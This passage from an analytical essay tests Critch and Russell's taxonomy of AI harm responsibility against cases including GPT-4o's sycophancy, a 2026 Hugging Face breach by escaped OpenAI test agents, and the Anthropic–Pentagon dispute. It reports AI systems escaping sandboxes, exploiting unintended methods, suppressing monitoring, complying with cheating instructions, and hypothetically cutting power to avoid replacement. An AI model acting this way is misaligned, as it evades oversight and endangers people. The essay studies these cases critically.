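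After the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. Long-term satisfaction and user benefit are the right targets, but they are harder to measure than clicks.

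The case is hard to classify even if the harm was large enough to qualify. OpenAI misjudged the update's importance, expecting "a fairly subtle update", which points to Type 2. But if the technology in question is ChatGPT as a whole, the company expected a major impact, and the case looks more like Type 3. The way the flattery arose also fits Type 3 better.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A problem rare enough to be missed in testing can still affect many people. Later in 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms. A random group of 50 testers would have only about a 3% chance of including one such person.

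### What could the creators have known?

Companies have a reason to say that a harm surprised them, so outsiders should look for evidence that dates from before it. OpenAI's behaviour, for example, supports its claim that it didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular. The company launched ChatGPT just before the winter holidays, and the site crashed within hours. If OpenAI had expected a huge audience, it would probably have prepared for one. Nick Turley, who became the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would not have wanted to release it then if he had known it would be a big deal.

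The evidence about the GPT-4o update comes mainly from OpenAI's published account of its mistakes and from employees who talked to reporters. Regulators can't rely on companies or employees to volunteer such information. OpenAI has promised to describe known limitations when it announces future updates, which would help. A stronger measure would require developers to record, before each release, how many users they expect, which harms they foresee, and which tests they have run or decided against. Companies might respond by listing every conceivable harm, so the record of tests would probably be more useful than the list of harms.

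Even a perfect record of what the creators expected would not settle whether their ignorance is an excuse. The tree classifies a catastrophe by what they expected, not what they should have expected, so a team that tested carefully and was unlucky can get the same type as a team that never tested. In most accounts of moral responsibility, blame depends on whether people could have known. By that standard, OpenAI deserves little blame for underestimating ChatGPT's audience, since its evidence pointed to a small one.

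OpenAI's excuse for the update is much weaker. Its guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one. In OpenAI's defence, its other tests looked good, and it says some expert testers felt only that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A company that delayed releases for every hunch would release very little. But the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a specific concern about sycophancy, and a test could have shown whether it was justified.

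The tree could also give companies a reason not to test for harms if regulators punish Type 4 more severely than Type 3. A company that finds a harm in testing and releases the product anyway belongs in Type 4, while a company that skips the test stays in Type 3. Regulators could avoid this by judging creators on what a reasonable test would have found, much as negligence law judges people by what a reasonable person would have done.

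By the end of April 2025, OpenAI could no longer claim it didn't know about its models' sycophancy. It went back to the March version, which had improvements in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman had publicly called that version, among others, "too sycophant-y and annoying".

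## When does going ahead with a known risk become willful indifference?

A company that keeps offering a product after learning that it causes harm can no longer say that the harm surprised it. Unless the company wants the harm, the case is Type 4, willful indifference, in the six-type tree. That name poorly describes a company that worries about the risk and works hard to reduce it but still goes ahead, yet the five questions have the same answers for that company as for one that doesn't care.

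### The company that kept testing

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 4 with a fictional company, X-corp, that relies on A/B testing, which means showing two versions of a product to different users and keeping whichever does better. X-corp's automated testing system constantly tries new settings to attract more users. The system learns that it can do this by causing users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The more people use the tools, the more everyone else needs them, so X-corp grows quickly and earns a lot of money.

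Some employees complain that nobody is properly checking whether users benefit, but the time never seems right to change such a profitable strategy. One employee gets an outside non-profit to audit X-corp's use of AI. The auditors can't work out what the testing system is doing. No regulation requires X-corp to make it understandable, and opponents of the audit argue that nobody has the technology to do so. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp continues to harm its users.

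The story is an imperfect example of Type 4. X-corp's managers have received complaints but no proof of harm. If they didn't expect a substantial risk, a literal reading of the tree would make this Type 3. Critch and Russell presumably chose Type 4 because the managers didn't look into the warnings they received. That is a sensible reason to blame them, but the distinction between Types 3 and 4 depends on what they expected.

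Critch and Russell want to put outside pressure on such a company by making methods for building beneficial AI worldwide industry standards, backed by professional codes, regulators, political pressure and law. Technology companies with many users could have to keep records of how they affect their users' well-being and accept continual outside examination.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, to make AI systems understandable enough to audit, developers should build understandable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. There is also a technical argument that this might reduce performance very little. The advice remains hard to follow because the leading AI systems are still huge neural networks.

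Auditors can find out whether a system does harm without knowing how it works. X-corp's auditors could have asked for an experiment, although an ordinary A/B test might have misled them. Suppose the harm a person suffers depends only on how many of their contacts have a certain feature. If X-corp gives the feature to a random half of a city, people in both halves will have about the same number of contacts with it on average, so both halves will suffer about equally and the test will show no harm. The auditors would need to compare whole cities with and without the feature, so they would need the power to order that comparison as well as permission to inspect the software.

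### Vague goals

X-corp's managers gave the system a goal and let it find the method, without ever telling it to set users against one another. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people cheat more when they can give instructions of this kind.

In the main task, people saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as what to report for a roll of two, and 12–16% were honest when they only had to choose a setting between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

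The die had already landed, so the machine could increase the profit only by misreporting the roll, and participants who chose profit had every reason to know this. The vague goal probably still made cheating more comfortable, because they never had to spell out the lie. A real business can also raise profits honestly, so an instruction to maximise them is much weaker evidence of a guilty mind. X-corp's managers might at first have expected their system to find better features, but that became harder to believe once employees had complained.

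Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human agents and for language models. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die task, the models complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced it most, but usually didn't eliminate it. An indifferent manager has always had to worry that some employees would refuse, but may not have that worry with AI.

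The stakes were small, and the models are now old, so these percentages don't predict how often executives would cheat or how often current models would help them. The finding about the effect of vague instructions is more useful because it concerns people and is less likely to go out of date.

### Four degrees of blame

Criminal lawyers distinguish more states of mind than the tree does. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template that many US states have drawn on, has four degrees of culpability. Applied to the harm that X-corp does to its users, they are roughly as follows:

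- Purpose: the managers want users to suffer.
- Knowledge: they may not want it, but they are practically certain that it will happen.
- Recklessness: they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence: they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and their failure to notice is a gross departure from reasonable care.

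The Code also covers people who avoid finding things out. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. If the complaints convinced X-corp's managers that the system was probably already harming users, the lack of proof would be a weak defense. If they sincerely saw no substantial risk, they were at most negligent.

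These rules are for criminal trials, and a company has no single mind to examine, but they are a useful check on the tree.

| Type | Closest degree of culpability | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Bigger than expected | Negligence, or no fault at all | Some creators mean to do a small harm, which then grows |
| 3. Worse than expected | Negligence, or no fault at all | Creators may have noticed a risk but thought it too small to count as substantial |
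| 4. Willful indifference | Recklessness or knowledge | Creators who take proper care and run a justifiable risk are not reckless |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Purpose | The harm they intended may be far smaller than the harm that followed |
| 6. State weaponization | Purpose | As in Type 5; the law may also permit the intended harm, as it does for some acts of war |

The most important difference is that a risk must be "unjustifiable" to count as reckless. A surgeon who begins a dangerous operation knows that the patient may die, but isn't reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance. Critch and Russell's question about risk has no exception for justifiable risks.

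The Code is also stricter because it generally counts a person as reckless about a harm only if that harm was within the risk they were aware of. Suppose a laboratory expects its model to make cyberattacks easier, but the model instead leaves millions of people unemployed. The case is Type 4 because the laboratory expected a substantial risk to society, but the laboratory may not have been reckless about unemployment.

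The name of Type 4, "willful indifference", is harsher than its definition. Under the Model Penal Code, reckless killing is normally manslaughter, but it becomes murder if it happens "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". The Code reserves the term "indifference" for the worst kind of recklessness, while Type 4 includes everyone who expected a substantial risk and didn't intend harm.

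### The people who signed the warning

Critch and Russell begin their paper with a public statement from 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three companies have since built much more capable systems. If one of those systems caused a catastrophe of the kind the statement described, the company's leaders could hardly claim they were unaware of the risk. The case would probably be Type 4, alongside X-corp.

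A signatory could object that the statement was about AI in general, while the question in the tree is about one group's technology. An executive may believe that the industry endangers humanity but that their own company's models don't. That belief becomes harder to maintain as the company gets closer to leading the industry.

The statement also gave no probability of extinction. Someone who thought it was one in a thousand could have signed and still denied that the risk was "substantial". But a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which seems substantial.

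In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, but did not claim it was fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

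People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In July, senior staff at the largest AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

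Hubinger's estimate was personal and covered AI from every developer, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic as a company expects from its own models. But after so many public warnings, executives at these companies can't plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk. People still dispute whether they are disregarding it and whether taking it is justified. Signing a warning is some evidence of concern, although it requires little sacrifice. Delaying a release, or abandoning a profitable product because it was unsafe, would be better evidence.

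One way to fix the tree would be to split Type 4 by asking, for example, whether the creators took all reasonable precautions and had good grounds for running the remaining risk. X-corp would clearly fail this test. Someone would have to judge what counts as reasonable, whereas the existing questions are mostly about facts. That drawback seems worth accepting, since otherwise one can infer little from the type about how much to blame anyone.

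### Does a careful developer make the world safer?

The usual defence of going ahead is that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the leading developers. They can do safety research on the most capable systems, influence the rest of the industry and perhaps build such AI first. If this is right, a company may expect a substantial risk from its own work and still reduce the total risk.

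The argument depends on probabilities like the invented ones here. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company leads and 15% if a careless rival does. If the careful company quits, the rival will lead. If it stays, it has a 40% chance of leading, so the total chance of disaster is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13%, and staying makes the world slightly safer.

But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the extra haste adds three percentage points whoever leads, the total risk becomes 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 18% = 16%, and the careful company would have done better to quit. Staying in the race lowers the total only if the company's care removes more risk than the extra haste adds, and nobody can measure either very well.

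Critics also point out that every company can use this defence. Stanciuc reports Coxon's view that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If each company believes it is the most careful, all of them will race, and most must be wrong. Thompson's objection to officials who say that someone else would have done the same applies here too.

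The *Model Penal Code* allows a similar defence for people who cause harm to prevent a greater one, but someone who recklessly created the need to choose between harms can't use it against a charge of recklessness. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that helped to start the race has a weaker defence than one that joined reluctantly.

Even if staying is better than quitting, those may not be the only choices. The staff who signed the July letter wanted the government to slow all companies down, so that none would have to fear being overtaken by others under the same rules. A company that uses this fear as its defence should welcome such a proposal. If it lobbies against rules that would also bind its rivals, its excuse becomes much less believable.

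Coxon also objects to private companies making this choice alone, since a mistake would affect everyone. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' reasoning. In a letter that Saunders (2024) included in testimony to the US Senate, current and former AI company staff wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about "the risk levels of different kinds of harm" and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

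The defence seems plausible as a reason for careful people to work in the field at all. It is a much weaker reason for any particular shortcut, because a company that takes the same shortcuts as its rivals gives up the greater caution that was supposed to justify its presence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 agents were involved over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The breach was serious, and although it was far from a societal-scale harm, it is a useful test of Type 4 because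 OpenAI and the state have both described what the company knew beforehand.

OpenAI published its own account in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

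Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI says they were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, and its investigation found that training may have encouraged such behaviour by sometimes rewarding models that succeeded through unintended methods. This resembles the vague goals in the Köbis experiments, but the participants there profited when the machine cheated, while OpenAI had little to gain from models that cheated on its tests.

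In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without the necessary safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", dismisses talk of "rogue" AI, and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state wants a court to end what it considers a public nuisance and to impose civil penalties. The state still has to prove these allegations.

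"Knowingly" and "foreseeable" support different degrees of blame. A company can knowingly work without enough safeguards and still not know that an attack will follow. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company could have predicted it, even if this one didn't, so foreseeability alone fits negligence. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which suggests recklessness if it ignored them but negligence if it missed them. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes a later newsletter in which Bonta made the harsher claim that the company "disregarded red flags".

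The state also alleges that when OpenAI trains and tests experimental models, it deliberately leaves out or removes protections that its public models have. A laboratory can have a good reason to do this, since a test with every protection switched on may not reveal what a model can do. But the laboratory then depends more on the test environment and the people watching it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a fuller version of the statement, the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

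Most of this reply concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, which is evidence that the company cares now, but not of what it expected in June. The claim that the problem is widespread has some support, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real-world systems during testing. This makes OpenAI's surprise more believable if the laboratories recognised the problem only after July. If they had already recognised it, OpenAI knew about the risk too, and a practice can be careless even when it is common.

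### Which type is it?

The state's account implies Type 4, since it describes a company that knew its models were dangerous and put growth first. OpenAI's account could fit either of two types, depending on what counts as the technology. If the technology is the experimental model in a single test, OpenAI presumably expected no effect on anyone outside. That makes the case Type 2, where Critch and Russell list laboratory leaks.

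If the technology is OpenAI's series of advanced models, the company certainly expected a major impact. According to the California Attorney General, it had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It therefore seems to have expected a substantial risk, so the case is Type 4 even if everything in its defence is true. The tree can't settle the central dispute, which is whether OpenAI took enough care.

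The four degrees of culpability are more useful here because they focus on particular decisions. If the staff who handled the June alert honestly concluded that the agents could do no damage outside the company, they made a mistake, possibly a negligent one. If they recognised a real danger and let the test continue to avoid a delay, they were probably reckless. It also matters whether they had heard about the earlier sightings. If one team had the warning and another made the decision, perhaps no individual knew enough to be reckless, although the company as a whole did.

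OpenAI's past warnings are good evidence that the company understood the danger. But if talking about a risk mainly creates evidence for a future lawsuit, companies will talk about risks less. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by crediting companies for precautions they took in response to their own warnings.

An outsider also needs records, as the auditors did at X-corp. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

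The records may become less reliable. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint mentions that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whatever a court decides about the July attack, OpenAI would find it very hard to describe another such escape as unexpected.

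## What changes when criminals or states intend the harm?

In the six-type tree, Type 5 (criminal weaponization) and Type 6 (state weaponization) both cover creators who intend harm. They differ only in whether those creators act for a government.

A drone that finds and kills a particular person works the same way whether a drug cartel or an army launches it. Critch and Russell say little about why they separate criminal use from state use, but the best reason is that different bodies can respond. A government can arrest the cartel's members, seize their money and put them on trial. The army's government has no comparable authority above it and answers mainly to other governments. Critch and Tsimerman's omnicide taxonomy also separates killing by states from killing by institutions and individuals.

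### Programs that nobody can take apart

Critch and Russell illustrate obfuscation, their remedy for Type 5, with a program that describes pictures. Its makers want to release it but don't want people to use it to study individuals, so it must refuse any picture with a person in it.

The makers could train the program only on pictures without people, but it might generalise and describe people well anyway. Critch and Russell prefer to train a second, simpler program that judges whether a picture is acceptable, and to join the two so that the combined program describes only acceptable pictures. A hacker who has the code could still find the part that writes descriptions and run it alone. Obfuscation would prevent this by scrambling the combined program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can separate its parts.

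Software companies have long scrambled programs with improvised methods, which people have eventually broken. Cryptographers have therefore worked on a stricter kind of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that are the same size and always give the same outputs. If some program of the same size as the picture describer gives the same answers and reveals nothing about how to get around the check, the scrambled describer must hide this too, because otherwise people could tell the two scrambled programs apart.

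The method is still impractical for large AI models. It replaces each simple step of a program with many cryptographic calculations, and a large language model performs billions of steps for every word. A model that normally writes 50 words a second would take 20 seconds per word if scrambling made it only a thousand times slower, and the real slowdown would be far worse. Critch and Russell list a more efficient version for neural networks as an open problem.

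Even an efficient version would have weaknesses. If the check wrongly accepts some pictures of people, the scrambled program will accept them too. An attacker could also collect thousands of the program's permitted descriptions and train a copy on them. The copy might then describe people, just as the original program might even if it had been trained without pictures of them.

Obfuscation also conflicts with the remedy for Type 4, which is to make AI systems understandable to auditors. A company could show auditors the original program, but independent researchers would have only the scrambled one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness can make AI safer, partly because outsiders can examine how a model works.

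Companies can already get much of the benefit of obfuscation by keeping a model on their own servers and running the checks there, since hackers can't take apart code they never receive. According to François and colleagues, most closed models that developers access over the internet have some built-in protection of this kind. This doesn't help once a company has published a model for anyone to download.

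### Who created a misused model?

A bigger difficulty with Type 5, as in the case of the delivery-drone software, is that most people who misuse AI didn't build it. Suppose a company publishes a model, and a gang uses it to shut down the computers of every hospital in a country. The type depends on who counts as the creator and, if it is the company, on what the company expected:

- The company is the creator, and it released the model as a research prototype that it thought few people would notice. This is Type 2.
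- The company is the creator, and it published the model even though its own tests had shown that the model could attack hospitals. This is Type 4.
- The gang is the creator, because it retrained the model to carry out attacks. This is Type 5.

The gang is most plausibly the creator if it retrained the model, less so if it only connected the model to hacking tools, and least so if it only typed in requests. But the gang's intent and the damage to the hospitals could be the same in all three cases, so it would be odd to stop calling the attack criminal weaponization just because the gang didn't need to modify the model.

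Critch and Russell don't settle whether the type depends on who created the AI or who deployed it. Their questions are about creators, but they describe Type 6 as AI "deployed by states", which would include a government that bought its AI from someone else.

One solution is to treat the gang's whole set-up, including the model, tools and instructions, as the technology, so that the gang is always the creator. But the classification then leaves out the company, even if the company ignored its own tests. Whichever party counts as the creator, the tree leaves out someone whose conduct matters.

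### Judging the builder and the user separately

François and colleagues offer a better approach, which distinguishes the intentions of a system's builder from those of its users. A system designed to do harm is like a weapon, and is likely to do harm in any setting. A general-purpose system is more like a hammer, with which people can hurt someone deliberately or by accident. Their paper came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024.

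The table applies this distinction to the tree. It assumes that the harm is societal-scale, that the builder is a single private group, and that a builder who means harm expects it to be widespread.

| Builder | User | Example | Type if the builder is the creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means harm | Means harm | A gang writes its own program to attack hospitals, then runs it | 5 |
| Means harm | Means no harm | News sites unknowingly use a model that its builder designed to spread falsehoods | 5 |
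| Means no harm | Means harm | A gang attacks hospitals with a model that a company published | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Means no harm | Means no harm | Hospitals rely on a transcription tool that invents treatments | 2, 3 or 4 |

If only the builder counts, a deliberate attack on hospitals can fall under the same type in the tree as a hospital's bad choice of software. François and colleagues call cases like the transcription tool "inappropriate deployments" and think both the builder and the user are responsible. They also argue that the debate about open models has focused on malicious people and neglected many of the most pressing risks, which come from careless use and well-meaning developers.

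A user's intent can be hard to discern and may change, so François and colleagues also consider the user's ability, which helps show how much the builder contributed. Suppose 1,000 people would like to attack hospitals but only 10 have the skill. If a new model raises that number to 200, the builder has enabled 190 people who couldn't have carried out an attack without it. Safeguards that a skilled attacker can get around may therefore still prevent most of the harm.

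The simplest way to fix the tree is to go through it twice, once for the builder and once for the user. In the hospital attack, the gang would be Type 5 and the company that built the model would be Type 2, 3 or 4. A prosecutor could then pursue the gang while a regulator examined the company's tests. If another firm had retrained the model before the gang got it, that firm would also need a type.

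This wouldn't settle how much blame each party deserves. François and colleagues put accountability and compensation outside the scope of their paper. Whether victims can sue a developer for what a criminal did is a separate legal question.

### When is an attack the state's responsibility?

If the user might be working for a government, the government may also be responsible for what the user did. Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and is attributable to it. Under the attribution rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, soldiers, police and government agencies act for the state even when they exceed their orders. A private group usually acts for the state only if the state instructed it or directed or controlled what it did.

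A state's control over an armed group can be difficult to prove. The United States armed, trained and financed the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own unlawful acts, but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because the evidence didn't show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A government that gave AI-guided drones to a militia might avoid responsibility for the militia's attacks in the same way, although supplying the drones could itself be unlawful.

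Cyberattacks add a more basic problem, since investigators may not know who launched them. A government may also tolerate a gang that attacks foreigners without giving it orders. Under the tree, this would probably be Type 5, but the police who could arrest the gang work for a government that doesn't want it arrested. The main reason for separating criminals from states then no longer applies.

Victims have few options even when a state is clearly responsible. Because of sovereign immunity, courts in one country generally can't hear claims about another state's military actions. The International Court of Justice upheld this principle in 2012, after Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes. The International Court hears only disputes between states, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. When Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance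 with the court's 1986 judgment against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution.

### Autonomous weapons

Courts can also try individual soldiers and officials for war crimes, but these crimes usually require intent or knowledge. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a school bus after misidentifying it as a troop carrier. The officer who launched it didn't intend or expect this, the programmers never chose a target, and the weapon can't be tried. Critics argue that such weapons create a responsibility gap like the one Matthias described for learning machines. Defenders reply that the officer decided to launch the weapon, and that the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do.

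The defenders are right that a state can't excuse itself by saying that the software chose the target. The critics have a stronger case about individuals. Their point matters because a state's responsibility is so hard to enforce that an officer's trial may be the only one. Still, by Thompson's standard, an officer who knew that the weapon often made such mistakes would have a poor excuse.

Weapons that don't fire by themselves can also raise these questions. François and colleagues say that fallible AI systems such as Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify targets, have caused a significant civilian death toll in Gaza.

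Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Midway through their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

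Every state had to agree to any decision. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the members agreed to start the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. They used that word because some of them objected to "negotiate". They left open whether the instrument would be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the agreement a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

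The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That would make it easier to show that a state had broken the law, though it wouldn't create a court to hear the case.

No state would be responsible for the lack of a treaty under Naumov and Tao's definition, because every state has to agree. That seems too generous to a state that blocks a treaty almost everyone else wants.

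### Giving states less reason to fight

Some people hope that drones could fight one another and settle wars without killing anybody. Critch and Russell think this would be a major improvement on current warfare if it went no further, but warn that the same technology is close to being able to kill people on a mass scale. They therefore look for ways AI could give states less reason to fight, though their proposals are mostly for early research.

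The first is a mediation tool. As a starting point, they suggest a cooperative video game in which only Alice can see the goal and only Bob has a controller. Alice can write Bob a message, which deducts points from the team's score, or choose one that an AI assistant suggests, which doesn't. The assistant therefore has to learn what Alice means and express it in a way that Bob can use. In a harder version, both players have their own goals, and the assistant can propose a contract that takes effect if both accept.

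The game is a sensible test of communication, but it leaves out much of what makes diplomacy difficult, such as lying and broken promises. A tool that mastered the game could also become harmful later, like the Corrupt Mediator, if its makers rewarded it for being used rather than for keeping the peace.

The other proposal is to find principles for sharing control of powerful AI systems, so that states don't fight over them. Suppose two countries build such a system together. Country A thinks there is an 80% chance that oil prices will rise next year, while country B thinks the chance is 20%. A mediator suggests that A should control the system if prices rise and B should control it if they don't. Each country believes it has an 80% chance of full control, which may look much better than a guaranteed half share, so both sign, even though one of them will be left with no control after a year.

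Critch and Russell describe this as a trade-off between a deal that looks good to both sides and one that treats them equally over time. The trade-off arises because the two sides have different beliefs, so Critch and Russell suggest that a mediation tool might help by bringing those beliefs closer together. An equal split would be less attractive to both countries at the start but probably safer, because the loser of the oil price bet would have a strong reason to break the agreement, perhaps by force.

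### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Critch and Russell also mention a simpler response to state weaponization: computer scientists can refuse to help design lethal autonomous weapons. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) shows what can happen when a company refuses part of what a government wants.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later events from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary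 Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept this term, and the company refused. In March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate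 Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised national security work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

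The tree works badly for this division between builder and user. Suppose the Pentagon had put Claude in charge of armed drones and a wider war had followed. If Anthropic is the creator, the case can't be Type 6, because the company didn't intend harm and the tree's question about state actors is therefore never reached. The case is Type 6 only if the technology is the whole drone system and the Pentagon is its creator. Judged separately, the Pentagon's part would be Type 6, and Anthropic's would probably be Type 4 if the company had sold the model while expecting a substantial risk of this kind.

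Responsibility also depends on who could have stopped the harm. A ban in a contract lets a company object or go to court, but the judges were worried about its more direct power to change how the model behaves. By Naumov and Tao's definition, a company that could make its model refuse to fly armed drones would share responsibility for what the drones did. The Pentagon's preferred wording would leave the choice of lawful uses with the government, and so more of the responsibility.

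The Pentagon has a good argument for its position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army can't easily rely on equipment that the supplier might disable during a war. But "lawful" is a weak limit because states haven't agreed on what the law should say about autonomous weapons, and sovereign immunity protects them from most foreign lawsuits. The company that built a model may also know more than the military about how often it fails. In 2025, François and colleagues wrote that organisations using general-purpose models for military surveillance and targeting had yet to show that they had developed the models rigorously enough to support safety claims.

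One company's refusal does little to limit the Pentagon, which can buy models from competitors. Refusing may also be expensive for the company. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Congress could do more by writing the limits into law. They would then apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself, whether or not any company was willing to lose a customer.

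## Can the AI system itself be the responsible party?

Every party considered so far has been a person or an organisation. An AI system that deceived and then attacked its makers would also seem to be a candidate, but the six-type tree has no category for it.

All five questions in the tree are about the creators, so the type can change even when the AI system's aim stays the same. Suppose a system that runs a country's power grid finds out that engineers plan to replace it, and cuts off the electricity to stop them. If the company that built the system expected only benefits, the harm is Type 3. If the company's tests had suggested that the system might do this, the harm is Type 4. If the system grew out of programs from dozens of firms, the harm is Type 1. If an army built the system to black out enemy cities, the harm is Type 6, even though the army never wanted it to cut off power in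 its own country.

Under Type 3, Critch and Russell discuss systems that deceive users or resist being switched off as examples of how a well-meant product can go wrong. Leaving out the AI's intent suits their purpose of finding policies that might work, because audits, professional norms and criminal penalties influence people. A regulator who learned that the grid system had acted deliberately would still have to deal with the company.

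The approach is harder to apply when AI systems build other AI systems. In the production web story, one company's software can upgrade the software that manages other firms. If such a program designed a successor that attacked people, the program's human makers might have had no expectations about the successor.

### Who, if anyone, meant to kill?

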